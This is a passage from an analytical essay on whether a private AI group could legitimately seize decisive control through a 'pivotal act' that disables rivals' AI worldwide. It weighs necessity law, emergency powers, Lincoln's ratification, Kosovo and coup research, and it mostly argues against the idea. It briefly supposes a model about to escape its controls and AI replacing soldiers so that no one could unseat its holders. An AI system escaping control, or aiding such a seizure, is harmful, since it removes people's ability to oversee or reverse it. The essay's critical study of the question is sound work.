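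The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker caught in an unforeseeable blizzard in the mountains. He finds a locked cabin, smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Most people think he is justified. A different hiker might be so cold and confused that he breaks in without noticing the open mountain hut across the path. He would be excused rather than justified, because he had no good reason to break in but it would be harsh to blame him.

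The backpacker doesn't come to own the cabin. He can't sell it or stay until spring just because he likes it, and Feinberg thought he should pay for the furniture. If the owner's nephew arrived, the backpacker could ask him to make room by the fire but couldn't order him to do chores unrelated to the emergency.

Courts have reached similar conclusions about boats. In 1904 Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a storm forced him to tie his sloop to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the sloop and injured the family. Occidental College's *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* quotes the Vermont court's view that necessity can justify entering someone else's land, and that this applies "with special force to the preservation of human life". In 1910 a Minnesota court thought a steamship's crew had been prudent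 to keep the ship tied to a dock during a storm, but it made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage to the dock.

Ploof's case helps the group's defenders because the dock's owner had no right to send the boat away. The group could likewise say that people have no duty to obey it, only a duty not to interfere. When its act affects every data centre in the world, a duty not to interfere could feel much like a duty to obey. But the dock owner's duty lasted only as long as the storm, and he didn't have to let Ploof decide who could moor there afterwards.

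The law gives even more protection to people who act for the public. Sussmann (1967), in *Private Necessity*, distinguishes someone who damages property to protect his own interests from a "public champion", who pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading through a town. According to teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School, the champion has a complete defence under American common law if he actually and reasonably believed that he had to act to prevent an imminent disaster, and acted reasonably. He doesn't need to hold any office, and the defence holds even if his belief was mistaken. He doesn't have to pay for the house unless a statute or constitution requires it.

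The defence of necessity is probably the best legal model for a private pivotal act, at least for the act itself. A company that reasonably believed a rival's system was about to kill everyone would be much like a man who pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading. But the defence covers a single act in a single emergency, and a ban on new chip factories would need permanent policing.

### Who decides that there is an emergency?

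States have long given themselves special powers for crises that last longer than a fire. The Roman Republic could place a *dictator* above its other magistrates, but a consul had to appoint him, usually at the Senate's request and for a particular task. He had to step down when he finished the task, or after six months at most. The historian Livy writes that during a plague in 363 BC the Romans appointed Lucius Manlius dictator only to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall. Manlius began raising troops for a war instead, and the tribunes, who represented the common people, forced him to resign.

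Nomi Claire Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, calls the Roman dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood". She argues that institutions and laws continue to constrain even the most extreme constitutional emergency powers, whereas scholars tend to present the dictatorship as a complete switch from normal government to a state of exception. The case of Manlius, who was appointed dictator to hammer in a nail, fits her view well. The constraints failed when Sulla, and later Caesar, took the title without the six-month limit. Both already commanded armies that nobody in Rome could resist, and a group with decisive control over AI would start from much the same position.

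John Locke also thought that somebody must be able to act when the law is too slow. In his *Second Treatise of Government*, the holder of executive power may use discretion where legislators couldn't foresee what would be needed, until the legislature can conveniently meet. Locke called this *prerogative*, the "Power of doing publick good without a Rule", and it could even go against the law. One of his examples is again pulling down an innocent man's house because the house next door is burning.

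Locke expected people to judge easily whether a ruler had used prerogative for their good. If they disagreed with the ruler, he thought no judge on earth could settle the matter, and the people could only "appeal to Heaven", by which he meant revolt. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, a law review article on emergency powers, finds Locke's account far too trusting, since it gives rulers the benefit of the doubt and leaves the public with a remedy that is very hard to use. A revolt against a group with decisive control would fail, so people wouldn't have even that remedy.

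The group also doesn't hold executive power in Locke's sense, because nobody entrusted it with any. A defender could cite Locke's view that where there is no government, everyone may enforce the law of nature against people who threaten others. Locke thought independent states were still in this condition with one another, so perhaps a company facing a worldwide danger is too. But he also thought people are biased judges in their own cases, and that this is one of the main reasons to have governments. The company would be judging a dispute with its own competitors.

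The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who became a prominent supporter of the Nazis, thought that the real ruler is whoever can decide to suspend the rules in an emergency. Current Affairs' *The Politics of Emergencies* (2020) quotes his most famous sentence: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argued that rules can't specify in advance what will count as an emergency, so somebody has to decide when to suspend them.

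Schmitt's sentence identifies the ruler but doesn't show that he ought to rule, so it doesn't give a group the right to act. If Schmitt is right, a company that suspended everyone else's right to build AI would become the world's sovereign, which is roughly what its critics say. Current Affairs adds that a system built around emergencies responds only to what powerful people call emergencies. A group of AI researchers might treat a rival's training run as an emergency, but not the failure of hospital computers that the group itself had just disabled.

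### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross wrote his article after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States was giving its officials new powers. He worried that such powers become part of ordinary law and remain after the crisis. He also doubted that any legal ban would stop a frightened government. His solution is to leave the law unchanged and let officials break it in extreme cases, provided that they admit what they did and submit to the public's decision to punish them or approve their actions.

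He illustrates this with police who are certain that a prisoner has hidden a bomb in a shopping mall and that only torture will make her reveal where. Gross would keep torture illegal without exception, but he expects the police to use it anyway and wants them to confess afterwards and face the consequences. He distinguishes the "obvious question" of what they should do to prevent a disaster from the "tragic question" of whether they could do it without serious wrongdoing, and a good answer to the first doesn't settle the second.

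The uncertainty about punishment is deliberate. A chief executive who was sure that a rival would kill everybody next week might sabotage that rival even if she expected twenty years in prison. If she thought the chance was one in ten, the prospect of prison might make her call the government first.

Captain George Little of the US Navy unknowingly took this kind of risk. During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them, and Little captured a Danish-flagged ship, the *Flying Fish*, that was coming from one. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order couldn't make the capture legal, and Little had to pay damages even though the court didn't doubt his motives. Congress later reimbursed him. In 1815 a court in New Orleans fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for ignoring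 one of its orders and imprisoning the judge. Congress repaid him 29 years later.

Gross has public officials in mind, but a private person could follow the same procedure. An engineer who broke into a rival's data centre could confess as readily as a naval captain. But the public also has to be able to punish whoever confesses, which would be difficult if a group had decisive control over AI.

### What states have agreed to

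The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty that most states have joined. Its Article 4 lets a government suspend some of the rights in the treaty during an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains the conditions:

- The government must officially proclaim the emergency.
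- Each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires in how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers.
- Some rights stay in force whatever happens, including the right to life and the bans on torture and slavery.
- The government must immediately tell the other states, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why, and must tell them again when it restores those rights.
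- Its main aim must be to return to normal.

Governments don't always meet these conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee complains that it has sometimes learned of an emergency only while reading a state's routine report, and it can't force states to comply. The conditions still matter because governments accepted them as limits on themselves. Article 4 applies only to states, so a company can't invoke it, but we can ask whether a company's conduct would meet the same standards.

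### Testing a pivotal act

All of these accounts except Schmitt's allow unusual powers against a real threat that other people can recognise, when nothing less harmful would work, and only to the extent necessary. They treat these powers as temporary. Most of them also have someone other than the actor judge what happened and approve or punish it.

Human extinction is a serious enough threat to meet even the demanding standard of the just war theorist Michael Walzer. Walzer argued that in a *supreme emergency* a country may do things that are otherwise forbidden, and he applied this to Britain's bombing of German cities while a Nazi victory seemed likely, roughly until the end of 1941. He thought the later bombing was immoral. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends a narrow exemption for attacks that are necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat.

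It is much less clear that other people could recognise the threat. In April 1861 any American could read in the newspaper that Confederate guns had fired on Fort Sumter, but an outsider looking at an AI that may escape control next month would see only a warehouse full of computers. Serious researchers also disagree about the danger. The group's belief could still be reasonable, and a reasonable belief is enough for the man who pulls down the house. But other people can only confirm that the belief is reasonable if the group shows them its evidence. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could appeal to the same idea. Two AI companies could certainly both appeal to it, each sincerely believing that the other was about to destroy the world.

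Critics of Walzer also object that he lets states do in an emergency what he condemns when terrorists do it. A private group might use this objection to defend itself, since it suggests that holding public office shouldn't matter. But any militia that believed its people faced destruction could use the same defense.

The group would also have to show that nothing less harmful would work. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, rejects Walzer's exemption because he thinks leaders always have a morally better alternative to attacking civilians, and often a strategically better one. His claim is hard to prove for every possible war, let alone for AI. Still, a group that had spent years preparing a pivotal act would have trouble explaining why it couldn't have used some of that time to warn people. A hiker who set out in January without a tent, planning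 to break into the cabin, would have a similar problem. If the group had helped to start the race it now calls an emergency, its claim would be weaker still, because legal systems often limit the defence of necessity for people who recklessly created the danger.

Whether a group's response is proportionate depends on how one measures proportion. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, so a group that only compared total harms and benefits could justify almost any harm. Article 4 is stricter because it limits each measure to what the situation requires, however large the threat. Under that rule, if the danger comes from enormous training runs, a group may not destroy the chips in a hospital scanner. A careful group could perhaps pass this test by leaving small computers alone.

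A time limit would be harder to accept. The backpacker can leave when the snow stops, but people's ability to build dangerous AI won't go away by itself. If keeping the world safe took thirty years, a group limited to six-month terms, as Roman dictators were, would need sixty in a row, each granted by somebody else. Gross points out that emergency powers outlast their emergencies even in democracies, and coup leaders have often extended their own. Defenders might answer that aligned AI could remove the danger within a year or two, in which case a few terms would be enough.

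The biggest difference between a pivotal act and the other arrangements is in who makes the decisions:

| Arrangement | Who declares the emergency | Who uses the powers | Who else can judge or stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | Senate and consul | Dictator | Other magistrates, after six months at the latest |
| Locke's prerogative | Ruler | Ruler | Legislature when it meets, or the people by revolt |
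| Article 4 | Government | Government | Courts, other states and a UN committee |
| Gross's proposal | Official | Official | The public, afterwards |
| Private pivotal act | The group | The group | Nobody |

A group with decisive control would declare the emergency, use the powers, decide when the emergency was over, and remain the only judge of its actions for as long as it liked. A defender can fairly reply that people who act in emergencies nearly always have to judge for themselves at first. The backpacker decides that the blizzard is dangerous, breaks the window and chooses when it is safe to leave. Nobody minds, because he has no one to ask and the owner can take him to court the following week. If a judge finds that the weather wasn't dangerous, he will have to pay for more than the furniture.

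### Lincoln asks Congress

Later approval might fill this gap. Abraham Lincoln's actions in 1861 are the usual example. When the Civil War began in April, Congress was out of session. Lincoln called up 75,000 militia and blockaded the southern ports, which he believed was legal. He then called for three-year volunteers and enlarged the regular army and navy, although those decisions belonged to Congress. In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, he admitted that he had taken these further steps "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress would ratify them.

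Lincoln was less candid about *habeas corpus*, a prisoner's right to have a court examine his detention. According to Teaching American History's edition of *Message to Congress in Special Session*, he had let his generals suspend it, although Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled in May that only Congress could. Lincoln asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted to avoid violating that one, and then denied that he had violated any. So he came close to following Gross's procedure on the army, but not on *habeas corpus*.

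On 6 August Congress approved Lincoln's orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers. The act, which Justia quotes, made them as valid as if Congress had authorised them beforehand. Congress was entitled to do this because it could have given the orders itself. It also had some power to refuse, since Lincoln was asking it for at least 400,000 men and $400 million to continue the war. It could also approve some of his actions and not others. The act didn't mention habeas corpus, and Congress didn't pass a law on that until 1863.

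But Congress would have found it hard to refuse. Republicans held 31 of 48 seats in the Senate and 106 of 178 in the House, according to Raymond's *The Life, Public Services and State Papers of Abraham Lincoln*. A Confederate army had just won the battle of Bull Run, a short march from Washington, and a member who thought the president had usurped Congress's powers could hardly vote to send the soldiers home. Refusing also becomes harder the longer someone waits to ask for approval, and Lincoln had summoned Congress on 15 April for a session that began eighty days later. Justice Samuel Nelson, dissenting from a U.S. Supreme Court decision on the blockade, observed that Congress could have met within thirty days.

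In August 1861 the Banner of Liberty, a newspaper, complained that this reasoning let a president violate the Constitution whenever he judged that the public demanded it.

Shipowners who had lost vessels and cargo before Congress met brought the blockade case, and they lost by five votes to four. The majority held that the president had to decide how much force the crisis demanded, and added that Congress had approved his actions anyway, as the study site Casebriefs notes. Nelson and three colleagues thought the early captures were void and that "no subsequent ratification could make them valid", because the owners had been trading lawfully when they lost their ships. Three years later, with the war over, the court ruled unanimously that the president couldn't set up military tribunals for citizens where ordinary courts were open. Teaching American History's *The Prize Cases* points out that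 all five justices who had sided with Lincoln on the blockade ruled against him this time. The judges were more willing to rule against the president once the danger had passed, but the court had survived the war and the government still had to follow its rulings.

After a pivotal act, parliaments around the world might vote to approve what the group had done, and many members might mean it. But they would have no power to stop the group by refusing. If Congress had refused to approve Lincoln's actions in 1861, he would have struggled to pay his new soldiers, and courts might have awarded damages. If the French parliament refused, the group's machines would go on destroying chips in France. Approval from people who can't refuse resembles consent under threat. Even when sincere, it couldn't give the group a right to rule, though it might be good evidence that the act was justified.

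It is also unclear who could give such approval. Congress could give it for Americans, though Nelson doubted that it could sign away the rights of British merchants. No legislature represents everyone whom a pivotal act would affect. The UN Security Council comes closest, but any of its five permanent members could veto a resolution.

### Illegal but legitimate

Perhaps the group can do the right thing without having a right to rule. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop the persecution of Albanians in Kosovo. The bombing was illegal because the Security Council hadn't authorised it, and Russia would have vetoed any authorisation. An independent commission of experts, set up by the Swedish prime minister, concluded in 2000 that the bombing was "illegal but legitimate". The commission called it legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people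 from oppression. By "legitimate" it meant roughly that NATO had sufficient moral reason to bomb, not that NATO had earned a right to govern Kosovo.

A defender can say the same of a pivotal act, since the survivors would find it hard to wish that the group had followed the rules and let everybody die. This is the best reply to the legitimacy objection, and it can be true even if every other argument for the group fails.

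Even so, the comparison with Kosovo flatters a private group. NATO's members were governments, most of them securely democratic, and they acted in public. Russia could ask the Security Council to condemn the bombing, though it lost the vote by twelve to three. On the day NATO suspended its campaign, the council placed Kosovo under UN administration, so NATO didn't govern the territory, although its troops stayed. An independent commission could then study the intervention and might have reached a different verdict. Kosovo still set an awkward precedent, which Russia later cited in defence of its own actions in Georgia and Crimea.

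Walzer gives a more troubled version of the reply, in which a political leader sometimes has to do something that is right in the circumstances but still morally wrong, and so ends up with *dirty hands*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* discusses the objection that this is a contradiction. The philosopher Kai Nielsen agreed with the objection, and held that a leader who picks the lesser of two evils has done the right thing and may feel guilty without being guilty. Absolutists conclude instead that the leader should not commit the wrong, because some acts are wrong whatever the consequences.

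Nielsen's view is tidier, but Walzer's makes better sense of how people might feel after a pivotal act. A shopkeeper in Lagos could be glad to be alive and still think the group had wronged her by taking control of her country's future without asking. On Nielsen's view, her complaint would be mistaken if the group had chosen the lesser evil.

Walzer's threshold for dirty hands rose over time. In 1973 his examples included a decent candidate who promises a corrupt local boss school building contracts in return for votes. By 2004 he thought that only the threatened death of a community could require dirty hands. A pivotal act to prevent extinction would pass either test. But an executive who accepted the earlier version might conclude that preventing extinction also required many smaller wrongs, such as lying to the board.

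### What the group would owe

Walzer suggested that we can recognise a moral politician by his dirty hands, which an immoral one would pretend were clean. A group that accepted this view would admit that it had wronged people, rather than claim that the emergency made it innocent. It would publish its evidence, including any that weighed against acting, and say who gave the orders and who was hurt.

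Thomas Jefferson believed that the Constitution gave him no power to buy Louisiana from France in 1803, but he bought it anyway. In a letter, he compared himself to a guardian who makes a good but unauthorised bargain for a child and later tells him, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me". That is the right attitude, though Jefferson didn't quite live up to it because, as Gross notes, he wrote this privately and didn't tell the public. It would be remarkable for an AI company with decisive control to say the same, provided that people really could disavow its actions.

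The group would also owe compensation. The law might not punish a public champion, but on Gross's account victims might still be able to claim damages even if the public approved of what was done. A chip manufacturer that had endangered nobody would have a strong claim, and so would the family of a patient who died when a hospital lost its computers.

Accepting punishment is the hardest part. Walzer admired the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill a Russian official and believe they should die for it. He observed that the state usually punishes people who break the law for moral reasons, but that there is usually nobody to punish politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state. A group with decisive control would be even safer than those politicians. Its leaders could appear for trial, but no court could hold or punish them against their will unless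 they first gave up control.

Gross's procedure works for Captain Little because he took a single action and then went home. If a group that had seized control of AI gave it up at once, other developers could rebuild and the danger might return. But if the group kept control until the danger had gone, its trial might come thirty years late, when some of the defendants and many of the victims were dead.

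A much smaller act would avoid this problem. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's newest model is about to escape its controls. Nobody will listen to her, and she has perhaps an hour. She cuts the power to the one data centre running it, sends her evidence to the authorities and waits for the police. A jury might well acquit her, and if it didn't, she would go to prison. By the next morning, somebody else would be deciding what to do about the model. Every other data centre in the world would still be running, so a defender of pivotal acts would say she hadn't done enough.

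## What happened when people seized power and promised to give it back?

A group that went further than the engineer would have to stay in control for a while, and everyone else would have to rely on its promise to leave. Soares expects alignment researchers to keep that promise, but none of them has been in a position to break it. Soldiers in dozens of countries have overthrown governments while promising to step down soon, and political scientists have studied what they did next.

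### Promissory coups

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls a coup *promissory* if its leaders say they are removing an elected government to defend democracy and publicly promise elections as soon as possible. The article's supplemental material sorts coups in democracies by what the plotters announced on taking power. During the Cold War, about a third promised a return to democracy. After 1989, 11 of 13 did. Since nearly all plotters now make this promise, outsiders learn little from hearing it.

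Bermeo looked at what happened after twelve successful promissory coups between 1990 and 2012. In Haiti, the officers who took power in 1991 never held the elections they had promised, and the elected president returned only after a foreign intervention in 1994. The other eleven coups led to elections, within five months in Honduras but only after more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. Bermeo found that political and civil rights improved substantially after only one of the twelve coups, the one in Lesotho.

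Coup leaders nearly always held the elections they had promised, though rather late, but holding an election did not always mean giving up power. After six of the eleven coups, two of them in Fiji, the winner was the coup leader himself or somebody the coup's supporters favoured. Opponents won after the other five, though not always because the coup leader had stepped aside. Soldiers had already killed Niger's coup leader in a second coup, and Pakistan's General Pervez Musharraf resigned in 2008 to avoid impeachment. Thailand's army let its opponents govern after the 2007 election, then seized power again in 2014 without promising elections.

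Bermeo thought it was too early to judge Fiji, where Frank Bainimarama had led the 2006 coup and won the 2014 election. Bainimarama lost the 2022 election and left office, sixteen years after the coup. Gambia's Yahya Jammeh lost the 2016 election and left only when neighbouring countries sent troops.

### Why elections became more common

Hein Goemans and Nikolay Marinov found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 put a leader durably in power, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. According to The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012), which describes an early version of the study, two-thirds of the countries that had a coup after 1991 held competitive elections within five years.

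*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) attributes the change mainly to foreign aid. The Soviet Union had been a major donor to poor countries, and its aid ended abruptly. In the 1990s the European Union, and later the United States, began to insist on prompt elections after a coup. A new ruler who refused could lose the aid that paid his troops, with no other donor to replace it.

Goemans thinks this pressure also affected who attempted a coup. An officer who knows he will soon have to face the voters gains little by seizing power, unless they prefer his policies to the current ruler's. Plotters with unpopular aims would therefore tend not to attempt coups, and there were fewer coups after 1992. Some who still seized power bargained over their departure. General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010, held elections only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

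### Democracy or another dictatorship?

Rulers can also use elections to stay in power, so OUPblog's *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy* (2016) looks instead at levels of democracy on the Polity index, a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. In countries that had a coup after 1991, the average score rose by less than one point over the next five years.

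Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, are more hopeful about coups against dictators. They studied authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008 and argued that a new ruler has reasons to democratise quickly because he needs legitimacy and economic growth. They thought even a failed coup could help by warning the dictator that he must reform. In their data, a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance that a dictatorship became a democracy, and successful coups had nearly the same effect.

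Other researchers have found that coups in autocracies most often lead to more autocracy and repression, as Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) report in *Clouds with silver linings*. Both findings can be true. Suppose that 2% of dictatorships become democracies in an ordinary year, and a recent coup raises the figure to 4%. Coups would then double the chance of democracy, but 96% of the countries that had one would still be dictatorships, and some of them may have a worse dictator.

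The two sides disagree about whether coups cause even that modest improvement, and the answer depends considerably on how researchers set up the comparison. Military governments suffer more coups than other dictatorships and also tend to give way to democracy more often, so a study that ignores this may credit the coups with a change that was likely anyway. Short-lived juntas can also distort the results. If officers overthrow an elected government and restore elections a year later, the country can enter the data as a dictatorship that democratised soon after a coup, even though the coup had ended a democracy.

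Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) revised Powell's earlier result in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*. They re-examined the 13 cases in which democracy had followed a failed coup. In six, a successful coup had also taken place recently, and in five more the ruler had fallen in some other way, such as assassination or mass protest. Only in Zambia and Madagascar had neither happened. The data also recorded when each transition ended rather than when it began, so they included some failed coups that were attempts to stop a transition already under way. Powell and his colleagues concluded that a failed coup usually pushes a country further in the direction it was already going, because it reveals the ruler's opponents and gives him an excuse to remove them.

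Dahl and Gleditsch used data on all countries from 1950 to 2019 to study why coups turn out so differently. They checked whether each coup came at around the same time as a large nonviolent campaign to change the regime. Their estimates for non-democracies imply that a successful coup without such a campaign lowers a country's Polity score by about one point in the first year, while a coup with one raises it by about 1.7 points. Crowds may gather where democracy was already likely, so the study can't prove that the campaigns cause the difference. But the explanation is plausible, since a new ruler facing a divided army and mass protests has good reason to make concessions. Even then, the gains often don't last. Dahl and Gleditsch cite a finding that half of all democratic transitions after coups fail within ten years.

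The outcome may also depend on who leads the coup. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, classified 477 coups and coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Coups by senior officers who already belonged to the political elite rarely opened the way to democracy and mostly rearranged the existing regime. Successful coups by officers outside that elite could bring the regime down and lead to either democracy or a new dictatorship. The outsiders' advantage came from breaking up an old dictatorship, whereas a pivotal act would overrule democracies too. The finding might therefore give defenders of pivotal acts only limited support, even though AI researchers are outsiders to most of the governments they would overrule.

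### Varol's defence, and Portugal

The best-known defender of some coups is the legal scholar Ozan Varol, who was born in Istanbul under military rule. After the Turkish coup of 1980, his parents burned every book they owned that looked remotely left-wing, for fear of prison. Varol (2017), in *The Democratic Coup d'État*, writes that he condemned all coups for most of his life. He changed his mind when he compared that coup with the one his grandparents had lived through in 1960, after which Turkey had an elected government within eighteen months and the most liberal constitution in its history. (The officers of 1960 also hanged the prime minister they had overthrown, and the army intervened again in 1971.)

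Varol calls a coup *democratic* when the military responds to popular opposition to an authoritarian regime, overthrows it, and soon holds free and fair elections. In *Egypt’s Non-Democratic Coup d’Etat* (2013), he adds the condition that elections could not have removed the old ruler, because he wouldn't have left. In *The Democratic Coup d’Etat* (2012), he argues that the officers still act in their own interest during the transition and try to write their preferences into the new constitution.

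Portugal is his main example. On 25 April 1974 a group of officers called the Armed Forces Movement overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted 48 years. Portugal held elections within two years. The military kept a constitutional role for itself but lost it six years later, and the country has been a democracy ever since.

The officers deserve much of the credit, but it is less clear that Portugal shows people keeping a promise nobody could force them to keep. According to Dahl and Gleditsch, the officers wanted to end Portugal's colonial wars and reform the army's relations with the government, and democracy wasn't a goal at the outset. Some were close to the Communist Party, and many people feared a Marxist dictatorship. Huge crowds celebrated the coup, and in 1975 anti-communist demonstrations strengthened the moderates within the army. *One, two, three MFA* recounts how the Armed Forces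 Movement itself collapsed amid the unrest in the second half of that year. Even in the favourable case, the people who had seized power were divided, and crowds helped decide which of them prevailed.

A pivotal act would have trouble passing Varol's test. Voters in France can remove their government, so a group that overruled it would fail his condition about elections, regardless of what it did to dictatorships. A defender could reply that elections can't help once everyone is dead, which is a real difference between extinction and an ordinary bad policy. But Varol's condition concerns rulers who refuse to leave, and after a pivotal act the group would be the ruler most able to refuse.

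### Egypt

Egypt's army removed the dictator Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, after weeks of mass protest, and promised democratic elections. It kept that promise, and in 2012 Mohamed Morsi became the country's first freely elected president. In July 2013, after more huge protests, the army removed him. It appointed a judge as interim president, promised early elections and said it did not want to govern.

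Varol wrote two weeks later that Morsi's removal was not a democratic coup. Morsi had won an election only a year before, and there was no sign that he would refuse to leave if he lost the next one. Varol allowed that the coup might still lead to a more inclusive and stable government. Within weeks, security forces had killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, won the presidency in 2014 with about 97% of the vote and later changed the constitution so that he could stay in office until 2030.

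The pressure that Goemans describes was weak in this case. The United States avoided calling the event a coup because that would have triggered sanctions, and Gulf states offered the new government $12 billion in aid. Crowds cheered the same Egyptian army in both 2011 and 2013. Bermeo doesn't count the 2013 takeover as a promissory coup, because Egypt wasn't yet a democracy by her measure, but the promise was much the same.

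### When the emergency doesn't end

Recent coups in Africa resemble a pivotal act more closely in one respect, because some of the officers were responding to a real and continuing danger. Armed jihadist groups have killed thousands of people in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. In January 2022 Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew Burkina Faso's elected president, blaming him for the insecurity, and promised a transition. The army kept losing ground, and eight months later younger officers led by Ibrahim Traoré removed Damiba. Traoré then extended the transition. Mali's military ruler, Assimi Goïta, promised elections for 2022 and then postponed them. Neither Traoré nor Goïta had handed over power by the time of Inclusive Peace's *Sahel Military Rule 2025 Status Update* (2026).

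Index on Censorship reports eight successful coups in Africa from 2021 to 2023. Thurston's *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?* found that only Chad and Gabon had formally completed their transitions. In both, the man who had taken power became the elected president. Guinea has since followed, and its junta leader won 86.7% of the vote in December 2025, according to Africa in Fact's *Instability in Africa's coup belt*.

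These rulers may have meant what they said, but they decided for themselves whether their countries were safe enough for them to leave. Western donors also have less influence in the Sahel than in the 1990s, partly because Russia now offers military support.

### How far does the record apply to an AI company?

Coup leaders who gave up power mostly did so because donors could stop paying, neighbours could send troops, or rival officers could stage another coup. Dahl and Gleditsch report that fewer than half of coup leaders stay in power for two years, and fewer than a quarter for six. An election can be the safest way out for a leader who fears being overthrown. More than a third of leaders who lose power by irregular means are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2% of those who leave in the regular way.

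A group with decisive control over AI would not have to worry about desertion or foreign armies, since its AI would replace the people who might desert and no army could remove it. The best guide to how it might behave is therefore probably the officers who faced the least pressure to give up power, and they tended to keep it. Before 1991, when Western donors rarely insisted on elections, most successful coup plotters stayed in power. Egypt's generals also stayed, with money from the Gulf.

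There are also good reasons to expect AI developers to behave better than army officers. Many officers wanted power all along and promised elections to keep foreign aid. Soares's researchers would have other reasons for their promise, and some of them find the idea of ruling anyone distasteful. Since nobody could overthrow them, they would have less need to jail their critics. None of the coup leaders in these studies was trying to prevent human extinction, and somebody who took power only for that purpose might be relieved to give it up.

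The sample is also small. Even if an AI company were a random draw from the same population as Bermeo's plotters, one improvement in twelve cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 40%. One in twelve is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an AI company would keep its word. The record is better evidence about what makes rulers give up power than about how often a new kind of ruler would do so.

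In one respect, giving up power would be harder for the group than for an army. Officers who hand over the government keep their guns, salaries and barracks, and they can seize power again, as Thailand's did. A group that kept its AI after the handover could also return, and nobody could resist it. To give up decisive control, it would have to give up the AI or let others become strong enough to stop it.

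People with overwhelming power occasionally give it up. Sulla resigned his unlimited dictatorship in Rome and retired to the country, although nobody could have forced him to. Before resigning, he had thousands of opponents killed and rewrote the constitution to suit the Senate. Other politicians undid many of his changes within ten years. A defender of seizing control over AI can cite him as proof that voluntary surrender is possible, but few people would want to live under the kind of rule that preceded it.

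Immunity like Djibo's in Niger may be a more practical way to encourage a handover, but it conflicts with the idea that the group should submit to punishment. The more certain its leaders were of a trial, the less reason they would have to leave. A promise of immunity might not persuade them either, because they couldn't enforce it after giving up control. Turkey's constitution protected the leaders of the 1980 coup from prosecution until voters removed that protection in 2010. Four years later, a court sentenced one of them, General Kenan Evren, to life in prison at age 96. AI developers who knew about Evren might decide to keep just enough power to protect themselves.

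## Would any other way of restricting AI be more legitimate?

A defender of private action can admit that the group might never give its power back, but argue that the alternatives have legitimacy problems too. An American president who banned large training runs worldwide would be giving orders to Brazilians, who can't vote in American elections. A treaty would probably need China's signature, though the Chinese public doesn't choose its government. And if nobody restricts AI, whichever company moves fastest decides for everyone. Since none of these options is perfectly legitimate, the defender concludes, legitimacy gives no reason to prefer a treaty to a seizure.

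Legitimacy comes in degrees, so one way of restricting AI can be more legitimate than another even if neither has everybody's consent. Suppose one block of flats is run by a committee chosen in elections that hardly anyone attends, and another by a man who changed the locks and gives keys to residents who do as he says. Neither has every resident's consent, but the committee plainly has the better claim to run its building. Comparing ways of restricting AI requires some account of what makes one claim better than another.

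### A standard for imperfect institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed such an account for bodies like the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders without being governments. They argue that such a body has a right to rule when its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations, and when other people have reason to follow the rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even if they dislike a particular rule.

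They reject some simpler tests of legitimacy. The consent of states isn't enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy may join a body like the WTO only because staying out would be ruinous. Global democracy isn't feasible, because the world has no common public and no political structure through which one could act. Anyone who insisted on it would have to reject every global institution, even the useful ones.

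In their own standard, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the better it meets these conditions:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. A few may refuse, but without such consent there is a strong presumption against the institution.
- It doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security.
- It has *comparative benefit*, meaning that it provides something people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better.
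- It has *integrity*, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its stated rules and goals.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, defends its controversial policies in public, and lets people challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers to them.

The last condition helps outsiders judge the others. They often can't see whether an institution keeps its own rules, but they can usually see whether it answers questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that won't answer to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, which gives the buyer a good reason to walk away even without finding a fault.

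They wrote about bodies that seldom use force, so an agency that shut down data centres might have to meet a stricter standard than theirs. But Keohane later adapted the standard for places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, and the world as a whole roughly fits that description too.

### One ban, enforced three ways

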